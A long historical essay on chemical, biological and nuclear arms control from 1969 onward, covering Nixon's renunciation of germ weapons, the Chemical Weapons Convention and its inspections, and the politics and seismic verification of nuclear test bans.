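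Meselson's influence is harder to measure because much of it was private. He argued that poor countries would benefit most from germ weapons, and Kissinger raised much the same point on 30 October when he asked whether a country could obtain them before nuclear ones. But Johnson's science advisers had questioned the weapons' value before Meselson delivered his petition, and Nixon's advisers recommended destroying the stocks. By November nearly every agency agreed. Kissinger also recommended keeping an option on toxins that Meselson opposed. Meselson probably helped Kissinger understand the issue and made the case more persuasive, but the decision is unlikely to have depended on him alone, because other officials supported it.

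Low military value has the strongest support in the records, but the term needs careful definition because the weapons worked. In *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the program in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker points out that Nixon ended the program just as it "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Secret trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. Tucker suggests that officials played down the weapons' usefulness partly to discourage poorer countries from seeking them. Mauroni also rejects the science advisers' claim that nobody knew how effective the weapons were.

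Vannoy himself told the review group that germs would be highly effective against civilians. They were expendable because the United States had nuclear weapons for the same purpose. It already had them in 1967, when the Joint Chiefs' objections stopped a promise not to use germs first. In 1969 the Chiefs objected again and lost on the much larger question of whether to give up germ weapons.

The biggest difference was that McNamara had sided with the Chiefs in 1967, whereas Laird opposed them in 1969. He did so because he was under pressure from Congress and the public, and because he thought that giving up germ weapons would help him keep gas. The biological program was also small and had little institutional support, since some of the people most likely to defend it cared more about chemical weapons. By contrast, the Chemical Warfare Service had defeated the Geneva Protocol in 1926 because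 its own existence was at stake.

Moral objections appear only briefly in the minutes. Kissinger asked whether such objections would stop the United States from using germs first even if it could hide the attack, and a State Department official said he could imagine circumstances in which it would use them. But Laird's remark that nobody could support biological warfare suggests that stigma had made the weapons a political liability, whatever officials privately thought of them.

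Verification played almost no part in the American decision. Nixon gave up the weapons even though an intelligence estimate earlier that year had reported signs that the Soviet Union was developing its own. Officials thought nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack, so they could accept the risk that the Soviet Union would keep its program.

### A treaty without inspectors

Over the next three years the United States destroyed its military stocks, and Nixon converted much of Fort Detrick to cancer research. His order allowed defensive research to continue, although the Nixon Foundation says he stopped all research. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had secretly kept small quantities of germs and toxins in defiance of the ban.

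The American renunciation made an international treaty easier to reach. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It went further than the Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of biological weapons, by also banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The convention let countries keep germs for peaceful purposes, including vaccines and defensive research.

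The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had a veto. The American officials who had discussed the British draft in 1969 knew about this weakness. In the October meeting a State Department official had suggested that verification would matter less if the United States had already limited itself to research.

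Ratifying the Geneva Protocol took longer. Nixon sent it to the Senate in August 1970, but the Foreign Relations Committee rejected the administration's view that it left countries free to use tear gas and herbicides in war. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Ford* said that the Senate was unlikely to act unless the administration changed its position. American troops had left Vietnam by then, so a concession gave up less. Ford agreed to renounce the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases, and to limit tear gas to defensive uses that would save lives. The Senate approved the Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1974, and Ford ratified both on 22 January 1975.

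### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 while secretly breaking it. In the early 1970s its leaders had expanded their biological weapons program and created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines but also did weapons research. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Because much of the equipment also had legitimate uses, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was being used for weapons.

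Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too. Wampler suggests that the CIA's secret stock and the difficulty of separating defensive from offensive research contributed to this suspicion. But the Senate exposed the stock in 1975, after the Soviet expansion had begun, so the disclosure could at most have encouraged the Soviets to continue.

In April 1979 anthrax, a disease that people can catch from infected animals, broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site. Meselson examined the Soviet account during the 1980s and thought it plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city and found that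 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Soviet program showed that Nixon's example had not persuaded the most important rival to stop. It also gave later American governments a reason to distrust arms agreements they could not check. It did less damage to Meselson's case for renunciation, which had never depended on Soviet good faith. The United States still had its nuclear weapons, and it had stopped doing research that poorer countries could have used to make a cheaper substitute.

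## How chemical arsenals were outlawed and destroyed, 1976 to 2026

Nixon kept chemical weapons in 1969, but the Army stopped making them that year and planned to resume with a safer design, the binary weapon. It contains two less toxic chemicals, stored separately, that mix to form nerve gas on the way to the target. In the mid-1970s the Army began asking for money to build a plant for binary artillery shells at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and Congress argued about the weapons for more than a decade.

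### The fight over binary weapons

The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* (1983), a paper in favour of the weapons, describes the early refusals. Congress turned down $5.5 million for the plant and $8.8 million a year later, saying arms control talks deserved more time. The Carter administration removed the plant's funding from its own budget while negotiating with the Soviet Union. Members of Congress revived the project in 1980 and soon paid for the plant, but the president still had to certify that production was necessary for national security. Reagan did so in February 1982 and requested $54 million for the first weapons.

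Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued against germ weapons in 1969, testified against the plan that May. *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983), the Senate Appropriations Committee's hearing record, shows that he argued mainly about military need. He agreed that the United States had to assume the Soviet arsenal was large and should equip its troops against gas. But modern masks and suits made soldiers almost invulnerable to gas, so the purpose of firing it was to make the enemy wear this gear, which would slow them down. Meselson calculated that gas shells would achieve this if they made up about 5 percent of American artillery fire, or up to 250,000 shells in a month of war in Europe. The existing stock was probably larger than that. Refurbishing an old shell would cost $20 to $30, while a new binary shell would cost at least $550. The Army had tested the binary shell only with substitute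 chemicals.

Senator Jake Garn of Utah agreed that the country had "far more than enough" gas. He wanted to replace the old weapons with binary ones because the binary ones would be easier to transport. Meselson replied that binary shells were heavier and bulkier to ship, and that making them might lead Europeans to demand that the United States remove the gas it already had in West Germany.

Supporters gave very different accounts of the old stockpile's condition. The Heritage Foundation reported in 1983 that 11 percent of the filled weapons were unserviceable. Hamm (1986), in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, a paper for the same foundation, put the usable share at only about 10 percent. Decay alone could hardly explain the difference. Hamm stressed that much of the ammunition was made for guns and aircraft no longer in service, and may have counted it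 as unusable for that reason.

Congress was closely divided over paying for nerve gas production. Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 615* records that in May 1982 senators voted 49 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have spent the money on protective equipment instead. The House refused the funds, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas* reported that Vice President George Bush broke a Senate tie in July 1983 to approve $130 million. NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas* reported that he broke another tie, 46 to 46, in November. But Congress did not agree to pay for production until 1985.

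Hamm lists three conditions attached to that agreement. The Pentagon had to report on tests of the Bigeye, a binary bomb with technical problems. NATO had to adopt the new weapons as a "force goal", or planned military requirement, and approve production of the shell. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Ministers Back U.S. Chemical Arms Plan* explained that many members of Congress saw no point in making gas that European allies would never allow on their territory. Allied defence ministers adopted the goal in May 1986. At least six governments objected but could not veto it, and no European ally agreed to accept the weapons in peacetime.

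That August, a Los Angeles Times (1986) editorial pointed out that the Pentagon had still not met another requirement, to produce an acceptable plan for destroying the old stockpile. Two days later the House voted 210 to 209 to delay purchases until October 1987 (Voteview, *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 750*). A compromise then allowed limited production, and the House upheld it 230 to 191 in May 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*). Reagan sent Congress the certification for final assembly that October (Reagan Library, 1987). In December Pine Bluff began making one of the two chemicals, ending what Time called a 19-year halt.

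The critics had delayed production for about twelve years, but they had not persuaded Congress to give up chemical weapons permanently. They had won votes from members who still wanted a chemical deterrent by raising doubts about cost, reliability and allied consent. This became harder once the Pentagon could say it had met the conditions. The program ended in 1990, according to the Department of War's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*, the same year that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production.

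### Iraq's use of gas

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops during their 1980–1988 war, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Iran, like Ethiopia in the 1930s, had little ability to retaliate with gas. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian forces and their Kurdish allies had just captured. The gas killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

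UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that gas had been used against Iranians, but the Security Council never imposed sanctions for it. In a May 1988 resolution, the Council condemned the continued use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq, and called on both sides to refrain. The Reagan administration, which was helping Iraq avoid defeat, suggested that Iran shared the blame for Halabja. The US Senate voted for sanctions against Iraq that September, but the administration opposed them and they never became law.

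Governments did more to restrict Iraq's supplies than to punish it. In June 1985 the members of the Australia Group, an association of mostly Western countries, agreed to control exports of five chemicals. By May 1991 the list had grown to 50, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1989, ten months after Halabja, 149 countries met in Paris and issued a declaration that reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and called for a treaty soon to ban possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, but did not name Iraq.

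Iraq's gas attacks made a treaty more urgent because they showed that chemical weapons were spreading beyond the two Cold War alliances. But the Soviet Union made the most important concession in the negotiations seven months before the attack on Halabja, so that attack could not have prompted it.

### Moscow accepts inspections

In April 1984 Bush presented an American draft treaty that would let international inspectors visit suspicious sites, with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) reports that some American officials had championed strict inspections because they were confident the Soviet Union would refuse. The federation wanted a treaty, and Meselson was its chairman, but its list of Soviet concessions gives some support to this account:

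| Date | What the Soviet Union accepted |
|---|---|
| February 1984 | Inspectors continuously watching the destruction of weapons |
| January 1986 | Inspections to confirm the elimination of weapons plants |
| November 1986 | Inspections of the civilian chemical industry |
| February 1987 | Immediate declaration of all stocks, with checks on site |
| August 1987 | Short-notice inspections without a right of refusal |

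American military and intelligence officials now had to consider admitting foreign inspectors to their own secret sites, and many disliked the idea.

Supporters of binary weapons credited them with changing Soviet policy. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, a 1986 statement from the Association of the United States Army, argued that the American halt in production had left Moscow little reason to bargain. The U.S. Army later wrote that binary weapons helped bring about the 1990 agreement. However, the Soviet Union had accepted all five kinds of inspection before Pine Bluff resumed work. The prospect of new American weapons may still have influenced Soviet leaders, since Congress had paid for the plant years before. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also accepting intrusive inspections in nuclear missile negotiations, which suggests a broader change in Soviet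 policy.

In October 1987 Soviet officials showed foreign experts a secret chemical weapons site at Shikhany, and in November Americans showed Soviet visitors a depot in Utah. In December the Soviet Union announced that it had no more than 50,000 tons of chemical agents; a year earlier, NATO had estimated about 300,000 tons. Nobody could check the Soviet figure at the time, but Russia later declared about 40,000 tons to international inspectors. Meselson had warned senators in 1982 that nobody knew whether the Soviet stockpile was larger or smaller than the American one.

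Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev signed an agreement on 1 June 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and cut each country's stocks to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002, with inspectors confirming the destruction. The agreement never took effect, but it had already made large chemical arsenals hard to justify.

The United States still wanted to keep some gas for retaliation. Under a plan Bush announced in 1989, it would have kept 2 percent of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. On 13 May 1991 he dropped this condition. Once the treaty took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation, and it would destroy all its stocks within ten years. Bush also stopped insisting on "anytime-anywhere" inspections.

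The Gulf War had ended less than three months earlier, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had not used its chemical weapons against the coalition's troops, perhaps because its leaders feared nuclear retaliation or the overthrow of their government. The victory made it easier to argue that the United States could deter or defeat an enemy armed with gas without using any itself. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and 130 countries signed it when it opened for signature the following January.

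### Inspections that industry could accept

A ban on possessing gas was hard to check because ordinary factories handle many of the ingredients. Some inks are made with thiodiglycol, for example, which can also be used to make mustard gas. Companies worried that inspectors would interrupt production or expose trade secrets.

Governments therefore tried out the inspections before agreeing on the rules. In February 1989 American officials held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant, and the Soviet Union and other countries later ran their own. That September, industry representatives at a conference in Canberra supported a global ban, agreed to police themselves and promised to keep working with governments to implement it. In the 1920s American chemists and chemical companies had lobbied against the much weaker Geneva Protocol. But by the 1980s poison gas was a small business that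 could damage a company's reputation, and firms had more to gain from shaping the inspections than from opposing them.

The convention gives each member 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has and any plants that have made them since 1946. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check these declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed.

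Members must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The strictest rules cover nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A country may keep no more than one metric ton of these in total, for research, medicine or protection against gas. The rules are looser for chemicals that industry makes in bulk. During a routine inspection, officials compare a plant's equipment and records with what the country has declared.

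A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The accused country cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection. Under "managed access", the country may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must try to answer their concerns in other ways. The 1987 draft allowed inspections within 48 hours of a request, while the final text lets the country wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before admitting them to the site. The delay protects military secrets but gives a cheating country more time to remove evidence. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would look foolish.

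### The Senate vote and the last stockpiles

President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. In March 1995 members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. The attack drew attention to chemical terrorism, but it was not enough to get the convention approved. In September 1996 supporters withdrew it from the Senate calendar because they feared losing the vote after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, opposed it.

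Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the convention that October, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate did nothing, American companies would face restrictions on trade in some chemicals, and the country would have no say in running the inspections. This deadline put pressure on the treaty's opponents, whereas in 1926 delay had helped opponents of the Geneva Protocol organise.

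The administration also negotiated with its critics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Senate resolution contained 33 conditions, and senators and the White House had already agreed on 28 of them. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, one opponent cited a poll in which 84 percent of Americans wanted a treaty banning poison gas worldwide. He said he would support such a treaty, but that this one would not achieve a worldwide ban. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April.

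Senators were giving up weapons that the armed forces did not plan to keep for much longer. The Army had begun destroying the stockpile in 1990, at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. In 1996 the government disclosed that it still had 30,599 tons of ordinary chemical agents and 680 tons of binary components. According to the Arms Control Association, these weapons were kept at nine depots, and the Army had to destroy them there because Congress had banned moving them in 1994. Residents near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky opposed incineration, and the Army neutralised most of the agent there with chemicals instead.

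The Army finished neutralising the binary chemicals in October 2006. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons in Kentucky in July 2023, sixteen years after the convention's original deadline. Russia had finished in 2017, and the United States was the last member of the convention with a declared stockpile.

### Violations

The OPCW has 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), but some of them have still used or hidden chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It surrendered about 1,300 tons of chemicals but did not declare everything. International investigators later blamed its forces for further sarin and chlorine attacks, and in 2021 other members suspended its voting rights.

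After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government began helping inspectors look for remaining chemical weapons. In August 2026, the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). They verified the destruction of the first chemical missile in November, according to Shatta's report for Syria's state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). Inspections had helped remove most of the arsenal Syria had declared, but finding the hidden weapons required a change of government.

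An assassin needs very little nerve agent, so inspections designed to find arsenals offer little protection. In 2017 attackers used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport. North Korea has never joined the convention. Russia is a member, and it finished destroying its declared stockpile less than six months before the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok agent, one of a group that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal survived, but a woman who came across a discarded container of it died. Another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia for both attacks, and Russia denied responsibility. In 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals.

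Most allegations of chemical weapons use in Ukraine concern gas that drives soldiers out of trenches. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The OPCW found CS, a common tear gas, in several sets of samples from Ukrainian positions, but did not say who had used it. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Even a mild gas can lead to escalation, because soldiers under attack cannot easily tell it from a deadly one.

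Similarly, a group of 23 countries accused Israeli forces in November 2025 of using chemical materials and riot-control agents against civilians, including Palestinians, according to the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (2025). Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it.

Scharre and Lamberth still count the modern chemical ban among the most successful arms agreements, because even an imperfect ban can reduce suffering. The United States and Russia together destroyed about 70,000 tons of chemical agents, and armies no longer openly plan to use nerve gas. Governments accused of using gas usually deny it, which suggests the stigma persists, though they also want to avoid sanctions.

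Old weapons also remain a problem. Japan has missed its deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it left in China during the Second World War, according to the Chinese delegation quoted in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warned in October that the United States, which spent decades destroying its own stockpile, had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

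## Underground nuclear testing, from 1963 to the threat of new tests

The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground, where they continued for nearly thirty years. Few people living far from the test sites noticed them. Specialists largely took over the argument about testing, and they disagreed about whether weapons laboratories needed the explosions and whether a country could hide them.

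### Why the laboratories wanted tests

Designers used most American tests to learn whether a new warhead worked and how powerful it was. Laboratories also tested whether an accident could set off a warhead and whether older models still worked.

The directors of the weapons laboratories argued that confidence in the arsenal would fade without tests. Plutonium and the explosives around it change with age, replacement parts never quite match the originals, and designers who have never seen a test may misjudge the effects. Critics replied that technicians could take warheads apart, inspect them and remake worn parts to the original specifications. They said only new designs needed tests, and stopping new designs was one of their main reasons for wanting a ban.

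President Carter heard both arguments in 1978, while his government was negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, who directed the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, told him that the arsenal needed testing. Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and two other weapons experts wrote to him that it did not. The critics were experts too, but the government relied on the sitting directors to vouch for the weapons. Carter never concluded a treaty, partly because of strong opposition within his administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

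### Measuring a distant explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed, in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount that President Nixon first proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and that Secretary of State Kissinger raised it to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted. The limit did not apply until 1976, which gave both countries time to test larger weapons first.

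Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, or yield, from the waves it sends through the ground. They usually measure P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as sound does air and arrive before other waves. Stations around the world record the height of these waves, and analysts average the results into a magnitude. They then work out the yield from a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction

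Analysts derive the values of A and B from explosions of known size. The correction allows for the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave, while the cooler rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. In 1965 an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons when analysts used the Nevada formula without a correction.

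In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating the yields of Soviet tests. Some Soviet tests then appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and during the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also exaggerated what a cheat could gain from measurement errors. The government said its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be measured above 600. Analysts could also reduce the error by combining different kinds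 of waves. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z). For three methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, that is a factor of about 1.5.

Small explosions posed a more serious problem for a complete ban. In an ordinary test, the bomb sits close to the surrounding rock and shakes it violently. If the bomb explodes in a large underground chamber instead, the pressure spreads over the walls and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Specialists call this decoupling. The United States tested decoupling in Mississippi in 1966, in a salt cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had created.

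Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a National Academies review that found decoupling in salt had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70 at most. The review's estimate for harder rock was a factor of only 20 to 40. A one-kiloton test would therefore look like about 14 tons in salt, or 25 to 50 tons in harder rock. Decoupling a larger test requires a larger chamber, which a country would have to dig unnoticed. Decoupling might therefore hide some tiny tests, but it was a poor reason to think that a country could secretly develop large hydrogen bombs.

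### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. American officials had reason to be suspicious. By van der Vink and Paine's count, the Soviet Union set off 61 explosions from 1984 through 1987 despite the 19-month halt, only one fewer than the United States.

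During the moratorium, a private group did what governments had failed to do in the early 1960s. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* traces the idea to a lunchtime conversation, probably in late 1985, between Thomas Cochran and two colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. Negotiators usually left verification until last, but Cochran wanted scientists to have the equipment working before governments agreed on a treaty, so that verification could not be an excuse for delay.

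The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986, as Amramina and Pilipenko record in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American project"). On 9 July an American team set up the first of three stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The scientists' own account, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), describes sites in granite hills with instruments in boreholes up to 100 metres deep. Because of the moratorium, there were no Soviet tests to record at first, so the team measured background vibration and how well the local rock transmitted earthquake waves. Analysts needed these measurements to correct their estimates. The agreement also provided for three stations near the Nevada site. Most of the American money came from private foundations.

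Khrushchev had feared that inspectors would be spies, but Gorbachev's government let Americans put instruments beside its main test site without any treaty. In 1987 the White House complained that seismologists had no "hard data" from the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 official stations there.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and instruments timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. The host country had to announce the test and admit foreigners beforehand, so the method could not detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear arms control, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this limitation as an advantage, since the longer negotiators spent on CORRTEX, the easier it would be to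 resist demands for a complete ban.

In August and September 1988 each superpower measured an explosion at the other's test site. In Nevada, two CORRTEX cables reportedly gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, although American officials said the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons.

Arms Control Wonk credits the private NRDC stations with prompting these official experiments. The administration also wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, so the stations were probably only one reason. In 1990 the American government stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely", and the Senate approved the threshold treaty 98 to 0.

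Van der Vink and Paine conclude that officials had used verification as an excuse to keep testing. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was not neutral, but a congressional research office had also found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations could match CORRTEX. The timing of American tests also supports their conclusion, since they continued after the dispute over Soviet cheating had faded and even after the Soviet Union's last test.

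### The Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement

On 12 and 17 February 1989, underground tests at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas, which Geiger counters in a nearby military settlement detected. On 26 February the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov read a statement against testing on television and called a public meeting. Two days later about 5,000 people came to the writers' union hall in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. They founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, in solidarity with opponents of the American tests.

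The Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement's *Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990) claims that the movement collected more than a million signatures in March alone. In an interview with Dmitriyev (1989), *Semipalatinsk-Nevada as viewed by a people's deputy of the USSR*, Suleimenov said that more than 50,000 people attended a rally near the site on 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing.

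After five months without tests, the army exploded a bomb at the site in July, another in September and two in October. Coal miners in Karaganda, who had gone on strike that summer, then threatened to strike again. They and the movement warned that other major enterprises in Kazakhstan would join them if there was one more explosion. The test on 19 October was the site's last.

Early in 1990 Moscow announced that it would phase out testing in Kazakhstan over three years and move it to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. That plan also met opposition, notably from Boris Yeltsin, the new leader of the Russian republic. The Soviet Union carried out its final test at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, closed the Semipalatinsk site on 29 August 1991, a week after a failed coup in Moscow had badly weakened the Soviet government.

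Nazarbayev later presented the closure of the test site as his own achievement. Kamila Smagulova, a researcher quoted in *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025), argues that this version leaves out the people who mobilised first. Igor Krupko, an official at a UNESCO centre in Almaty, says in the same article that the movement prevented 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. The movement has a strong claim to have ended testing in Kazakhstan, because tests there stopped when the miners threatened to strike, before Moscow had chosen to close the site.

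But it depended on political conditions that were new to Soviet citizens. Gorbachev had allowed contested elections and freer public debate, and had already tried to negotiate an end to testing. In the United States, police arrested thousands of protesters at the Nevada site during the 1980s, but the protests had no comparable effect on the tests.

### Congress halts American tests

By 1992 the United States had lost its main reason for testing. The Soviet Union had dissolved, and the American laboratories had few new warheads to develop. Gorbachev had announced another testing moratorium in October 1991, which Yeltsin continued as president of Russia, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992. In July President George Bush tried to prevent stricter limits by promising no more than six tests a year, all for safety and reliability. Critics thought tests were least necessary for those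 two purposes, which were now the only ones the administration defended. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, had already argued that the laboratory could keep existing warheads reliable without testing.

On 3 August the Senate voted 68 to 26 to stop testing for nine months and eventually to end it. Seventeen Republicans supported the measure, the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported. The law allowed up to 15 tests after the halt, mainly for safety, and none after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that. Bush's staff had threatened a veto, but Democrats had attached the measure to a bill that also paid for the superconducting super collider, a giant physics machine in Texas, a state Bush needed in the coming election. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*, a senior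 Republican source said this was partly why the White House gave way. The House passed the bill by 224 votes to 151, and Bush signed it. The United States had carried out its last test on 23 September.

The collider helps explain why the president didn't veto the law, but not why so many senators voted for it. Senators saw much less value in testing after the Cold War ended, and the critics had a bill ready. If nobody had campaigned for a ban, the same senators might still have let testing continue at a lower level.

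### What the laboratories got in return

The law left President Clinton free to order more tests in 1993. The laboratories wanted to conduct the permitted tests, but his new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, also invited outside critics to discuss the question. One was the physicist Frank von Hippel. In his memoir *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), he describes a meeting with O'Leary as laying the basis for Clinton's decision that the country could maintain its weapons without testing. He may overstate the importance of a meeting he attended, but O'Leary controlled the laboratories' budgets, so persuading her mattered. Clinton extended the moratorium that July, and in 1995 he endorsed a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosions.

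To replace the tests, the government created a program called stockpile stewardship, which cost roughly $4.5 billion a year in its early years. It paid for some of the world's fastest computers to simulate warheads, X-ray machines to photograph mock bombs as they implode, and a stadium-sized laser at Livermore to heat and compress tiny fuel pellets. In Nevada, scientists also ran subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had completed 28 by August 2014, according to a second Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

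Stewardship served a technical purpose, because simulations and experiments can reveal problems in ageing warheads. It also gave the laboratories money, prestigious machines and interesting work. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had demanded well-funded laboratories in return for accepting a partial ban, and Clinton offered much the same bargain for a complete one. The arrangement ended American nuclear explosions, but the institutions that had wanted them remained strong. Some opponents of nuclear weapons disliked it because the laboratories kept much of their ability to design new ones.

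### A treaty that never took effect

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out up to eight more tests in French Polynesia. He said the data would allow France to rely on simulations afterwards. People rioted in Tahiti, campaigners sailed toward the test site, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996, and then closed the site. The protests may have shortened the series, but Chirac had already promised to sign a complete test ban when the series ended.

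Negotiators in Geneva had been drafting that ban since 1994. The conference worked by consensus, and India blocked the text in August 1996, partly because it did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September. This route was unusual, according to *30 years later* (2026), written for IPPNW, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons.

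The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a global monitoring network and on-site inspections. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. The monitoring network already operates, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified by early 2026, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

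The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Corden describes hurried hearings and three days of debate, in which senators questioned whether the weapons would stay reliable and whether monitors could detect cheating. Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, had negotiated test limits for the Reagan and Bush administrations. He warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if other countries carried out tests too small to detect. The Federation of American Scientists reports the physicist Sidney Drell's reply that monitors could detect, in time to respond, any testing that threatened American security.

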